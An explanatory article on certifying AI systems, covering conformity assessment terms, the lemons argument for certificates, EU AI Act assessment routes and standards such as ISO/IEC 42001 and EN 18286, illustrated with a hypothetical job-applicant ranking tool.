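# Certification of AI systems and human oversight as a route to trust

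## What is AI certification, and why might it produce trust?

AI certification is a procedure in which an independent assessor examines an AI system, or the organisation behind it, and attests in writing that it meets a stated set of requirements. These may concern accuracy, security, record-keeping or the treatment of different groups of people. They often include human oversight, meaning that people monitor the system in use and can intervene to prevent or reduce harm. Certificates have long been used in other fields, from the energy use of household appliances to quality management in factories, but they are recent in AI. Malta's government had launched a scheme for AI systems by 2021, and the European Union's AI Act requires an assessment before sale for high-risk systems, the categories subject to the Act's full set of safety requirements.

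A hypothetical software company sells a tool that scores and ranks job applicants using their CVs and application forms. A recruiter sees the ranking and may overrule it. A supermarket chain thinking of buying the tool can watch a demonstration and read the brochure, but it cannot see how the tool treats people with career gaps, or whether the company ever checked.

### Declarations, customer checks and certificates

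The standard vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which write international technical standards. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is any stated need or expectation, so an assessor always checks a product against what has been stated. If the requirements for the ranking tool leave out age, a tool that marks down older applicants can still conform.

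Three parties might do the measuring. The software company can test its own tool and publish a statement that the tool meets the requirements. ISO/IEC calls this first-party attestation a declaration, and it remains one if the company hires a consultant but controls the consultant's work. The supermarket can run the tool on last year's applications and compare the ranking with the people it hired. This is a second-party assessment because the supermarket has a user's interest in the tool, and the ISO/IEC vocabulary has no special word for the resulting statement. Finally, a body that is independent of the company and has no use for the tool itself can do the assessment and issue the statement. Only this last arrangement counts as certification. The definition does not prohibit the company from paying the certifier.

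Each has a weakness. The company knows the tool best but has the most to gain from a good result. The supermarket has the right motive, but it sees only what the company lets it see, and the next customer must repeat the work. A certifier can do the work once for everybody and can ask to look inside the tool, but then everybody depends on the certifier. The usual safeguard is accreditation. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a report from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, explains that a national accreditation body attests that an assessor is competent to carry out a particular kind of assessment. There are therefore separate standards for the product, for the body that certifies it (ISO/IEC 17065), and for the body that accredits the certifier (ISO/IEC 17011).

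The public usually sees certification only as a label, the mark or seal on a website or a box. The certificate itself has a scope, which might be one version of the ranking tool, used for shop-floor jobs, in one language. A label seldom has room for those details. ISO/IEC also notes that the assurance a certificate gives is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

### Trust and trustworthiness

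Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing trusted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* makes this distinction and also separates justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, whose object really is trustworthy. If a supermarket bought the ranking tool because a respected body had certified it, its trust was justified, but it was not well-grounded if the tool later proves worthless. Many philosophers would add that only trust can be betrayed, whereas a person who relies on an alarm clock can only be disappointed. Research on AI mostly uses a less demanding notion of trust. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) gives the common definition, a user's willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of a system when the outcome is uncertain. This definition is enough for somebody deciding whether to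 buy software.

Trust is valuable to those who give it only if they place it well, as the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009). She added that an audit which encourages trust in the untrustworthy is not worth having. She was speaking after the banking crisis, when Bernard Madoff's investors were a recent example of misplaced trust. She was also sceptical of polls, which can show that people trust doctors more than journalists but not whether those attitudes follow the evidence. By the same reasoning, a survey showing that people trust AI products more when they carry a seal is no evidence that the seal works. Distrust can also do harm. If the ranking tool is better than tired recruiters at spotting good candidates, a supermarket that refuses to use it will miss people it should have hired.

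Automation researchers call the aim calibrated trust, or appropriate reliance, which means following a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) distinguishes calibration, which requires people to recognise when a system is reliable and adapt to it, from having a high or low average opinion of the system. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) offers a sharper test. It treats all trust as trust that a system will keep a particular "contract", meaning some stated thing it should do, and considers that trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. In principle, one could check this by changing the system's ability to keep the contract and seeing whether trust changes too. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), calibration experiments typically do something close to this by varying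 how trustworthy a tool is and measuring how much people rely on it.

The same test applies to certificates. If an update broke the ranking tool so that it scored applicants almost at random, the supermarket's managers would not notice, because their confidence rests on the certificate and not on the tool. Their trust is still warranted if the certifier would notice the fault and withdraw the certificate, but otherwise it had little to do with the tool even before the update.

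### The market for lemons

The main argument for expecting certificates to help is economic. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, George Akerlof (1970) asked what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His example was used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad one. Suppose that the quality of cars, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But buyers see only the price, p. Owners will sell only cars worth p or less to them, so the average quality on offer is p/2. The average car is then worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer, which is less than the price. Lowering the price does not help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them. No cars are sold in this version of the model, though in milder versions the market survives with mostly lemons in it.

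Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, apply the argument to AI. A firm that pays for safety teams and adversarial testing describes its product in the same words as a firm that does neither, so buyers discount both claims equally and the careful firm cannot charge for its care. They argue that voluntary disclosure does little to help, because a firm that publishes its system's weaknesses exposes them to regulators, plaintiffs and competitors while a silent rival does not, and because nobody has verified the disclosures. The paper is a work of advocacy from a body called the Digital Trust Council, and its market evidence is thin. It cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, of whom 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likelier to succeed financially and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.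 The survey shows that investors find quality hard to judge, but not that careful firms are losing sales.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. In the experiment, 330 people each faced 30 decisions about skin lesions, loan applications and hotel reviews, which they could make themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right about 90% of the time and bad ones, or lemons, about 15%. Participants who had no information about individual systems delegated less when lemons were common, as the theory predicts, but they adjusted far too little. They used AI too rarely when three systems in ten were lemons and too often when nine in ten were. Unlike Akerlof's buyers, who know the average quality and protect themselves by walking away, these participants misjudged the average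 and kept using bad systems. The experiment had fixed prices and no real sellers, so it doesn't show whether good developers would leave such a market, but it does suggest that missing information harms buyers as well as careful sellers.

Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the problem, among them guarantees, brand names and licences. Guarantees and brand names work when customers eventually find out what they bought, but much of what matters in AI stays hidden from them. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021), an early statement of the case, argues that certificates can help here. It borrows two terms from the management literature. Credence attributes can be detected only across many observations. Bias in the ranking tool is an example, since no single rejection can reveal it. Potemkin attributes, such as how thoroughly the company tested the tool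 before release, cannot be detected from outside at all. A certifier can gather the observations needed to check the first kind and ask for the internal records needed to check the second.

The argument has two gaps when applied to AI. First, Akerlof's market fails because the seller knows more than the buyer, and he notes that trade goes on if both have the same estimates of quality. A company that has never checked its ranking tool for bias may know no more than its customers do about whether it is biased. A certifier would then have to produce the missing information, which is harder than passing on what the seller already knows. Second, buyers pay only for what they want. The applicants whom the tool wrongly rejects are not its customers, and if the supermarket does not much care about them, a certificate of fairness will not raise the price it is willing to pay.

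### Four links

Even where buyers do care, a certificate helps them only if the requirements capture what matters, the tests detect failures, the certifier is honest and competent, and the audience reads the certificate correctly.

Cihon and colleagues use the term "means-ends decoupling" for a failure of the requirements, in which everyone meets the criteria but the scheme does not achieve its purpose. For example, the ranking tool might be required to give the same applicant the same score twice, and do so, but base that score on the wrong things. They use "symbol-substance decoupling" for cases where a certificate misdescribes the product, which can happen because the test was too weak to find a fault or because the certifier did not look hard. Their remedies are repeated assessment and qualified independent assessors who collect their own evidence, since an assessor who reads only the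 applicant's documents is easy to mislead. Akerlof had made a similar point about schools, which certify their pupils' talents. Employers have to find the school credible, and even able pupils suffer if their school has a poor reputation.

The audience is the part of a certification scheme that designers most easily neglect. O'Neill argues that systems of accountability should both create incentives for those under scrutiny and supply evidence that outsiders can use, and she thinks many do the second badly. An accurate but long technical report doesn't help a shop manager, and turning it into a readable score requires someone to make assumptions on the reader's behalf.

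Doing one part of certification well does not make up for doing another part badly. For example, if a requirement is pointless, nobody should act on a certificate that a system meets it, even if the test was flawless and the certificate is accurate.

### What a certificate is worth

An example shows how much the tests, the certifier and the choice of applicants matter. In a hypothetical market of 1,000 ranking tools, 700 are reliable, so a buyer who picks one without further information has a 70% chance of getting a reliable tool. A strict certifier and a lax one both pass 90% of the reliable tools that apply, but the strict one passes 30% of the unreliable applicants and the lax one passes 70%.

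| Case | Reliable tools: apply / pass | Unreliable tools: apply / pass | Reliable share of certified tools | Reliable share of uncertified tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict certifier, every tool applies | 700 / 630 | 300 / 90 | 87.5% | 25% |
| Lax certifier, every tool applies | 700 / 630 | 300 / 210 | 75% | about 44% |
| Strict certifier, 20% of reliable and 60% of unreliable tools apply | 140 / 126 | 180 / 54 | 70% | 70% |

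The strict certificate helps the buyer a good deal when everyone applies, though one in eight certified tools is still unreliable. With a lax certifier, most of that gain is lost, and the buyer's chance of getting a reliable tool rises by only five percentage points. In the bottom row, the certifier is as strict as before, but the certificate carries no information because unreliable tools were three times as likely to apply, which exactly cancels the test's ability to tell them from reliable ones.

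Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general relation:

odds that a certified tool is reliable = odds in the whole market × (application rate of reliable tools ÷ application rate of unreliable tools) × (pass rate of reliable applicants ÷ pass rate of unreliable applicants)

For the strict certifier with universal application, the odds are 7/3 × 1 × 3, or 7 to 1. With the lopsided applications, they are 7/3 × 1/3 × 3, so they remain at the initial 7 to 3.

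This pattern of applications is plausible. A well-known company may see no point in paying for a certificate, while an unknown company with a doubtful product has a strong need for one. Cihon and colleagues warn that burdensome assessments can keep qualified applicants away, and they recommend giving those who do apply something to lose if they fail. If that reversed the application rates, so that 60% of reliable tools and 20% of unreliable ones were submitted, about 95% of the tools certified by the same test would be reliable.

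The share of bad systems, or "lemons", already on the market matters just as much. Erlei and colleagues give a good accuracy label to every good system and a third of lemons, whatever the share of lemons on the market. Participants who could see the label chose lemons less often. When three in ten systems are lemons, seven out of eight systems with a good label are sound. That falls to two out of three when six in ten are lemons, and to one in four when nine in ten are. A supermarket manager who sees a seal on a website can't tell how many bad tools are on the market or which companies chose not to apply.

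## Which AI systems must be assessed before sale, and by whom?

When assessment is voluntary, the makers of doubtful products may be the keenest to apply. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by making assessment compulsory for high-risk systems. In most cases, however, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) does the assessment itself. The Act requires an outside assessor only for some biometric systems and some AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. In July 2026 the EU postponed these requirements to December 2027 and August 2028.

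### How a system comes to be high-risk

Article 6 of the Act defines high-risk systems in two ways. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's text of the Act with the 2026 changes marked, gives the current wording. One definition relies on a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The applicant-ranking tool falls under employment. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example.

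Under the other definition, an AI system is high-risk if certain EU product safety laws require a third-party assessment of the system itself or of a product that uses it as a safety component.

A provider can decide for itself that its system is not high-risk, even if the system belongs to a listed area. The system must pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. A program that converts CVs into a common file format might qualify. The provider documents its decision and registers the system in an EU database, and the authorities can ask to see the reasoning.

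The company behind the ranking tool can't use this exemption, even though a recruiter makes the final choice and the ranking could be seen as preparation for it. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, and scoring applicants on their personal data to predict how well they would do a job is profiling.

### The ranking tool's route

Article 43 prescribes a procedure called internal control for every listed use except biometrics. This procedure does not involve a notified body, an assessor that an EU country designates for legally required checks.

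The company makes three checks, set out in Annex VI of the Act. It verifies that its quality management system (its written procedures for developing, testing and monitoring its products) satisfies the Act. It examines the tool's technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems, which cover risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security. It also confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match that documentation.

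These checks require the company to examine its training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, such as past hiring decisions that count against people with career gaps. The company must also test the tool before sale against metrics and thresholds it has defined in advance, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

But the company chooses the thresholds. The Act requires them to be "appropriate to the intended purpose" and gives no figures. Two companies could therefore sign the same declaration after applying different tests. One might pass its tool if the average scores of equally qualified men and women differ by less than ten points out of a hundred, while a stricter rival might allow two points and run the same comparison for older applicants.

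That document, the EU declaration of conformity, states that the tool meets the requirements. By drawing it up, the company takes responsibility for that claim. The company must keep the declaration for ten years. It also puts the CE marking, familiar from toys and kettles, on the tool and registers the tool in the EU database. The company can then start selling the tool.

The ranking tool can reach this point without any outside assessor having seen it. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, the supermarket chain is relying on a declaration, not a certificate. When a notified body has taken part, its identification number follows the CE marking. The ranking tool's marking has no such number, but few managers are likely to notice this or know what it means.

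Public authorities can step in once the tool is on sale. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can demand the documentation, and equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights can obtain it through these authorities. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The risk of a fine gives the company a reason to assess itself honestly, but the deterrent is weaker when breaches are less likely to be caught, and bias is hard for any one applicant to detect.

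### When biometric systems need a notified body

The rules are stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, categorise them by their physical features, or infer their emotions. For example, a company that sells cameras to pick out banned spectators in a stadium crowd may need an outside assessor, depending on whether it has followed harmonised standards. These are European technical standards that carry legal weight once the EU cites them in its Official Journal.

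If the company has applied such standards in full, it may choose between internal control and a notified body. It must go to a notified body in any of these cases:

- no harmonised standards exist and the Commission has issued no substitute rules, known as common specifications;
- the company has not applied the standard, or has applied only part of it;
- common specifications exist but the company has not applied them;
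- the Official Journal has published a standard with a restriction, in which case the duty covers only the restricted part.

The notified body assesses the company's quality management system and technical documentation. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts up to four years. The company may choose any notified body, unless the system is for the police, immigration or asylum authorities or an EU institution, in which case a market surveillance authority does the assessment.

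The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, transferred responsibility for some outside assessments to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. This applies when a system's provider also developed the general-purpose AI model underneath it, or when the system is built into a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission has a notified body carry out the assessment on its behalf, and the provider pays that body directly.

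Under these rules, outside assessment of biometric systems is partly a temporary measure. Every provider needs a notified body while standards are missing, but once the standards are complete, a provider that follows them can assess its own system. The stadium company's cameras would be just as intrusive as before, and the only change would be that the company had detailed standards to check them against.

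### AI inside regulated products

Software that looks for tumours in medical scans follows a different procedure because it is a medical device, and EU law already prescribes how manufacturers of medical devices must demonstrate safety. The Act adds its requirements to that existing procedure rather than creating a second one. The assessor who examines the software under medical device law also examines its data, accuracy and human oversight, along with the manufacturer's quality management system.

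Notified bodies that already work under the product laws may also assess the AI if the national authority has checked their independence and their competence for the task. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

Some manufacturers on this route can assess their own products, although the definition of a high-risk product might suggest that all of them need an outside assessor. Some product laws generally require third-party assessment but allow self-assessment by manufacturers who follow harmonised standards. The European Union confirmed in its 2026 amendments that manufacturers can still use this option when a product contains high-risk AI. They may do so only if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for the AI.

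The amendments narrowed this route in other ways. AI used only for convenience, user assistance or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A product also falls outside the definition if it needs third-party assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. The route no longer covers machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

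### What harmonised standards do, and where they are

The Act's requirements are broad, for example that training data be "sufficiently representative". Harmonised standards are supposed to turn these requirements into procedures that engineers can follow. A provider that follows such a standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must treat its system as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

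Suppose a standard set out how to test recruitment software for age bias. If the ranking tool's maker followed it, an authority that suspected age bias would have to produce evidence against the tool. Because standards are voluntary, the company could instead test in its own way, but it would then have to justify its method from scratch. A notified body would not be involved in either case. For most listed uses, standards affect the criteria providers use to assess their systems, but not who carries out the assessment.

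The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers. A system that follows a cybersecurity standard, for example, is not presumed to meet the requirements on data. A weak standard can also make a poor system harder to challenge.

Most of these standards do not exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that in May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025, and that the two bodies missed both that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published one harmonised standard in October 2026, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, and are still developing the rest. That standard covers how a company runs its work, but does not define what makes a ranking tool accurate or adequately supervised.

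The Commission can fill gaps with common specifications, which give the same presumption. It may do so if no suitable standard is likely to appear within a reasonable time and the standards bodies have declined its request, missed the deadline, departed from the request or paid too little attention to fundamental rights. A provider that does not follow a common specification must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

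### The new dates

The missing standards were one of the European Union's main reasons for postponing the rules. Countries had also been slow to appoint authorities and set up assessment arrangements, and legislators concluded that the burden on companies was heavier than expected. The requirements for listed uses, including recruitment, will now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

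Both dates are fixed, so the rules will take effect even if the standards are not ready. In that case, the ranking tool's maker will have to assess it against the Act's general wording. Makers of biometric systems will need notified bodies unless common specifications are available, as will product manufacturers who had hoped to rely on standards. Further delay to the standards would therefore increase demand for outside assessors.

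The rules are more lenient for older systems. If the company first sells its ranking tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the tool to new customers without an assessment, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. A supermarket comparing two tools in 2029 might find that only one has been through internal control, and that one may be the less well known.

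### How much outside assessment is enough?

Staff of the German Accreditation Body, which checks the competence of German certifiers, think the product route has a basic flaw. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026), Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues argue that the Act classifies risk in a way that neglects the dangers specific to AI, because it borrows procedures from older product laws. They also question whether several of these procedures suit AI at all.

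The wording of Article 6 supports their first point. The high-risk status of AI in a product depends on whether the law covering that product requires a third-party assessment, and legislators generally decided this with mechanical, electrical or chemical hazards in mind. An AI component that tends to fail on unfamiliar inputs could therefore count as high-risk in one product but not in another.

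Their second point also has some merit. Some traditional procedures examine a specimen of the product and then check that the factory makes faithful copies. This works well for a pressure valve but less well for AI. Copies of software are identical, so checking them reveals little, and an AI system can behave well on one hospital's scans and badly on another's. However, the Act adds requirements on data, accuracy and robustness to whatever procedure the product law prescribes. How much the critique matters in practice depends on how thoroughly product assessors check those added requirements.

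Jacobs and colleagues know the assessment business from working in it, but their employer would get more work if the law required more assessment by accredited bodies. Their article appeared eight days before the Official Journal published the amendments, which kept the approach they criticise. Legislators relied on product law even more by moving AI in machinery to the machinery law.

The case for self-assessment starts with a shortage of assessors. In the Act's recitals, legislators explained that existing certifiers were experienced in product safety, but that the listed uses pose different kinds of risk, so outside assessment should stay limited at first. An inspector who can test a lift may not know how to check a ranking of shop assistants for age bias.

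It is unclear how many notified bodies EU countries have designated under the Act so far. Only these bodies may carry out the Act's third-party assessments. *Notification*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a country must verify that a body is fit for the work and then inform the Commission and the other member states. The Commission must publish a list of notified bodies. Even a high total could hide gaps, because each designation covers only particular types of system. For example, a body approved for emotion recognition may not be approved for medical devices.

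Requiring an outside assessment for every listed system could cause long delays. In a hypothetical case where 3,000 systems had to be ready by the same date and 20 notified bodies could each assess 50 a year, the queue would take three years to clear. Companies would pay the fees and lose sales, and small companies would suffer most. Useful systems would reach people late. Pressure to shorten the queue could also make assessors less careful.

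These are good reasons for not requiring outside assessment everywhere at once, but weaker ones for never requiring it, since the number of assessors depends partly on whether the law creates work for them. Self-assessment in recruitment also has little else to back it up, because rejected applicants have no power as customers.

Article 43 of the Act allows the Commission to move other listed uses to assessment by a notified body, in whole or in part, without a new law. The Commission must first consider how well internal control has protected people and whether notified bodies have the capacity. It will be hard to judge how well internal control has worked until the rules have been in force for some time.

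### South Korea and the United States

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, relies even more on persuasion. It covers "high-impact" AI, which includes systems used to make hiring decisions. Companies must manage the risks, arrange human supervision and keep records, and they can ask the science ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact. They should try to obtain outside verification or certification before selling a system, but they may sell without it. Public bodies are supposed to give preference to verified products, so the ranking tool's maker would have a much stronger commercial reason to seek a certificate if it hoped to sell to ministries than if it sold only to supermarkets.

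The United States does not require a federal assessment of recruitment software before sale, but it is strict about medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration, a government agency, decides whether most devices of moderate or high risk may go on sale. A company with new scan-reading software usually tries to show that the software is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. Devices without a suitable predecessor, and those with the highest risks, need a fuller review. Accredited outside reviewers may do the initial review of some devices, but the agency makes the final decision. In Europe, the maker of the same software would normally choose a notified body and pay it for the assessment.

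Public review doesn't remove the difficulty the German critics describe. Comparing a new device with an older one is most informative when the new one can fail only in familiar ways, but AI software may fail in ways its predecessor could not.

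## What does each kind of certificate attest?

A company that advertises itself as "AI certified" may hold a certificate for how it manages its AI work, how it develops products, one particular product, or what an employee has learned. These need different assessors. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* lists separate standards for product certifiers, bodies that audit management systems (ISO/IEC 17021-1), and testing laboratories (ISO/IEC 17025). A supermarket chain comparing ranking tools may see several kinds of certificate on suppliers' websites and can draw quite different conclusions from each.

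| What the assessor examines | Main evidence | What a pass means | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation | Policies, risk assessments, internal audits, staff interviews | The company manages its AI work as the standard requires | Nobody assessed the risk of bias |
| The development process | Design, test and incident records for each product | The company has working procedures for meeting the law | Engineers released a version without the planned test |
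| The system | Test results, data, sometimes the model itself | The tested version met stated criteria | Scores drop too far when a CV contains a career break |
| A person | Exam answers, proof of experience | The holder showed the required knowledge | A recruiter cannot explain what a score means |

### The organisation: ISO/IEC 42001

The best-known AI certificate is for organisations. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), usually known as ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation directs its AI work. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply the standard, including a sole trader, so the supermarket could seek a certificate for the way it uses the ranking tool.

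If the tool's maker wants one, it first decides which parts of its business to include. Its senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff assess the risks and, separately, how the tool could affect people such as job applicants. They then choose controls, which are measures that reduce the risks, such as checks on training data or a rule about who may approve a release. An annex to the standard lists reference controls. The company records in a "statement of applicability" which of these it uses and why it leaves out the rest.

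The company must also check that all this happens in practice. An internal auditor might compare last year's ten releases with the release procedure and find that two have no bias report. The standard's term for this is a nonconformity. The company must write the two missing reports and also remove the cause, perhaps by blocking any release that has no report attached. Senior managers review the results and decide what to improve.

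Outside auditors then assess the company in two stages. Ireland's standards authority, NSAI, which offers this certification, describes Stage 1 as a readiness assessment in which auditors review the documents, the scope, management's commitment and the design of the controls. This stage usually takes only a day or two, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*. In Stage 2, the auditors interview staff and observe the company's processes to check whether it does what its documents describe. The company must correct any serious nonconformity before it can receive the certificate.

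The auditors may look at more than paperwork. Under ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), the certifier must ask in advance whether the client will withhold any confidential material, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier cannot do an adequate audit without that material, the audit cannot go ahead. But the auditors are judging how the company manages its AI, so they check that the company tested its ranking tool and need not run a few hundred applications through it themselves.

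They also judge the company largely against its own plans. ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation set its own AI objectives, and defines effectiveness as the extent to which it carries out planned activities and achieves planned results. By that definition, a company whose objective allows a ten-point gap between men's and women's scores has been effective if the gap is nine points.

### What is on the certificate

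*Certificate No. 450027* (2026), which the certification body LL-C issued to the Danish company Auditdata, shows how little such a certificate reveals about any product. It runs for three years from April 2026, with a first surveillance audit due within a year. It covers the use of AI in consulting, in internal processes, and in support of software development and the operation and improvement of products. It names no AI system. It also states, as ISO/IEC requires on all such certificates, that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The ranking tool's maker could therefore mention its certificate on the company website, but could not use it as grounds for putting a seal on the tool.

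Certificates vary a good deal in scope. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, obtained one in November 2024 that covered four named AI services, and its first surveillance audit a year later produced no findings. The certificate gives customers no information about AWS's other services. Even for the four it covers, a clean audit means that the auditors found no fault in the management system, but the services could still make many mistakes.

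According to CEPA, a policy institute, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM also hold certificates. CEPA describes ISO/IEC 42001 as AI's first global trust mark, but concedes that a certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that Gemini is free from bias. In spring 2026, BSI (2026), a British standards body and certifier, reported that still only "a small number" of organisations were certified.

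### The development process: EN 18286

EN 18286, the only harmonised standard for the AI Act so far, also concerns management, but it is tied much more closely to the product. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it to Article 17, the Act's rule on quality management systems.

*EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, a presentation for BSI by Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), distinguishes the two standards by what they give assurance about. ISO/IEC 42001 gives assurance about the organisation, while EN 18286 gives assurance that a defined set of AI systems conforms to the Act. Accordingly, "quality" in EN 18286 means satisfying the regulations, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights, rather than satisfying customers and other interested parties, as it does in general quality management. A ranking tool that pleases supermarkets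 but discriminates against applicants would therefore be a poor product under EN 18286.

The company must keep evidence for each system throughout the system's life. For the ranking tool, that means recording the requirements, checking that the engineers built what they specified and that it works for its purpose, and controlling how they collect and label data. After selling the tool, the company must monitor it and report serious incidents to the authorities. Naderi and colleagues find that ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent of incident reporting, or of the strategy that a provider needs for complying with the Act.

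Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the draft standard, that the draft also doesn't allow a provider to select from a list of controls, which it can do under ISO/IEC 42001. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), includes an annex on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights. The ranking tool's maker might use it to plan meetings with trade unions or older jobseekers. But the annex is "informative", which in standards means that it offers guidance and imposes no duty.

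The distinction drawn by BSI's staff holds up, although BSI sells training and assessments for AI standards and so has an interest in telling customers that one standard is not enough. The draft has whole chapters on developing and operating individual products, in addition to the chapters on leadership, planning and resources that it shares with ISO/IEC 42001. Naderi and colleagues see a high overlap in those shared parts, so a company with one certificate has already done some of the work for the other.

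In March 2026 CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard, and it is now also called EN ISO/IEC 42001. The "EN" prefix does not give it the legal effect of EN 18286, though the names are easy to confuse. Smith reports that the EU's AI Office said in 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the Act.

An EN 18286 certificate can also mean less than it seems to when the holder makes no high-risk systems. Naderi and colleagues estimate that an auditor could assess such a company against about 47% of the clauses as written and another 37% with some reinterpretation. The remaining 16% or so, which deal with the regulatory core, would not apply. They warn that the "quality" on the company's certificate comes close to "an empty statement" unless the company clearly declares which requirements it has adopted.

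Neither standard sets a maximum error rate, because each applies across many industries and no single figure would suit both a tumour detector and a program that sorts CVs. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves targets to the organisation, and EN 18286 refers back to the Act, which gives no figures. A buyer therefore cannot learn from either certificate how often the ranking tool is wrong.

### The system itself

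Before an assessor can certify a system, somebody has to choose what to measure, how to weigh the measures against each other, which data to use and what scores count as a pass. Careless choices can make the result worthless. For example, if 20 out of 100 job applicants are suitable, a tool that rejects everybody is right about 80 of them, so it would pass a test that required only 80% accuracy.

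BSI offers model testing as a complement to ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Its testers examine models and datasets for fairness and robustness, among other things, and take several of their measures from ISO/IEC standards on classification performance, bias and neural networks. Such standards help different laboratories measure the same property in the same way, but they do not specify how much bias is acceptable. The testing produces a report, which is not yet a certificate that the system meets stated criteria.

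Singapore's government launched AI Verify in 2022 as a voluntary testing framework with its own software. A company can use the software to measure its system's fairness and robustness, and it also answers a list of questions about its procedures. The scheme was not designed to set an ethical standard or to guarantee that a tested system is free of bias. When the company does the testing itself, the report is a first-party statement, however good the software is.

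IEEE CertifAIEd, a scheme from an international association of engineers, certifies particular products. An assessor checks the product against criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. Much of the evidence is still documentary, such as records showing that the developer considered who might suffer from bias, so a product's certificate can depend largely on what the organisation wrote down.

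AIUC-1 relies more on testing the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, introduced it in 2025 for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The scheme requires policies and safeguards, and it also calls for outside testers to probe an agent repeatedly for faults such as invented answers and unsafe use of software tools. The tests give buyers more direct evidence than written procedures do, though their value depends on how closely they resemble the agent's real work.

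### People

Certificates for people attest to knowledge or experience. The International Association of Privacy Professionals, for instance, offers an exam-based credential in AI governance. Arai and Jankovic, in *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps*, compare AI certification with the arrangements that let people trust a restaurant, such as safety training for the staff who handle food. Training makes a cook less likely to serve spoiled fish, but it doesn't prove that the fish served tonight is fresh. Similarly, a certified recruiter may know how a ranking tool can go wrong and still approve its ranking without reading it when tired.

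### One tool, two certificates

Suppose a fault makes the ranking tool count only the years an applicant has worked since their most recent career break. If a woman worked on supermarket tills for twelve years, cared for a parent for two, and has been back at work for one, the tool counts one year of experience. The fault lowers the score of each applicant like her by 20 points out of 100.

The company's procedure for finding bias looks sound. Before each release, staff compare the average scores of equally qualified men and women and block the release if the gap exceeds two points. In the test data, 100 of 1,000 women and 20 of 1,000 men have had a career break. Without the fault, the two groups would have the same average score.

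- The women's average falls by 100 × 20 ÷ 1,000, or 2 points.
- The men's average falls by 20 × 20 ÷ 1,000, or 0.4 points.
- The gap is 1.6 points, so the release goes ahead.

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would find a risk assessment that mentions sex discrimination, a control for it, a signed report for every release and an internal audit confirming that nobody skipped the test. The company would rightly get its certificate, because it has done what the standard requires. An unusually alert auditor might ask about career breaks, but the standard doesn't mention them. An audit against EN 18286 would have a somewhat better chance of exposing the fault, because it would examine how the company validated this particular tool and handled customers' complaints.

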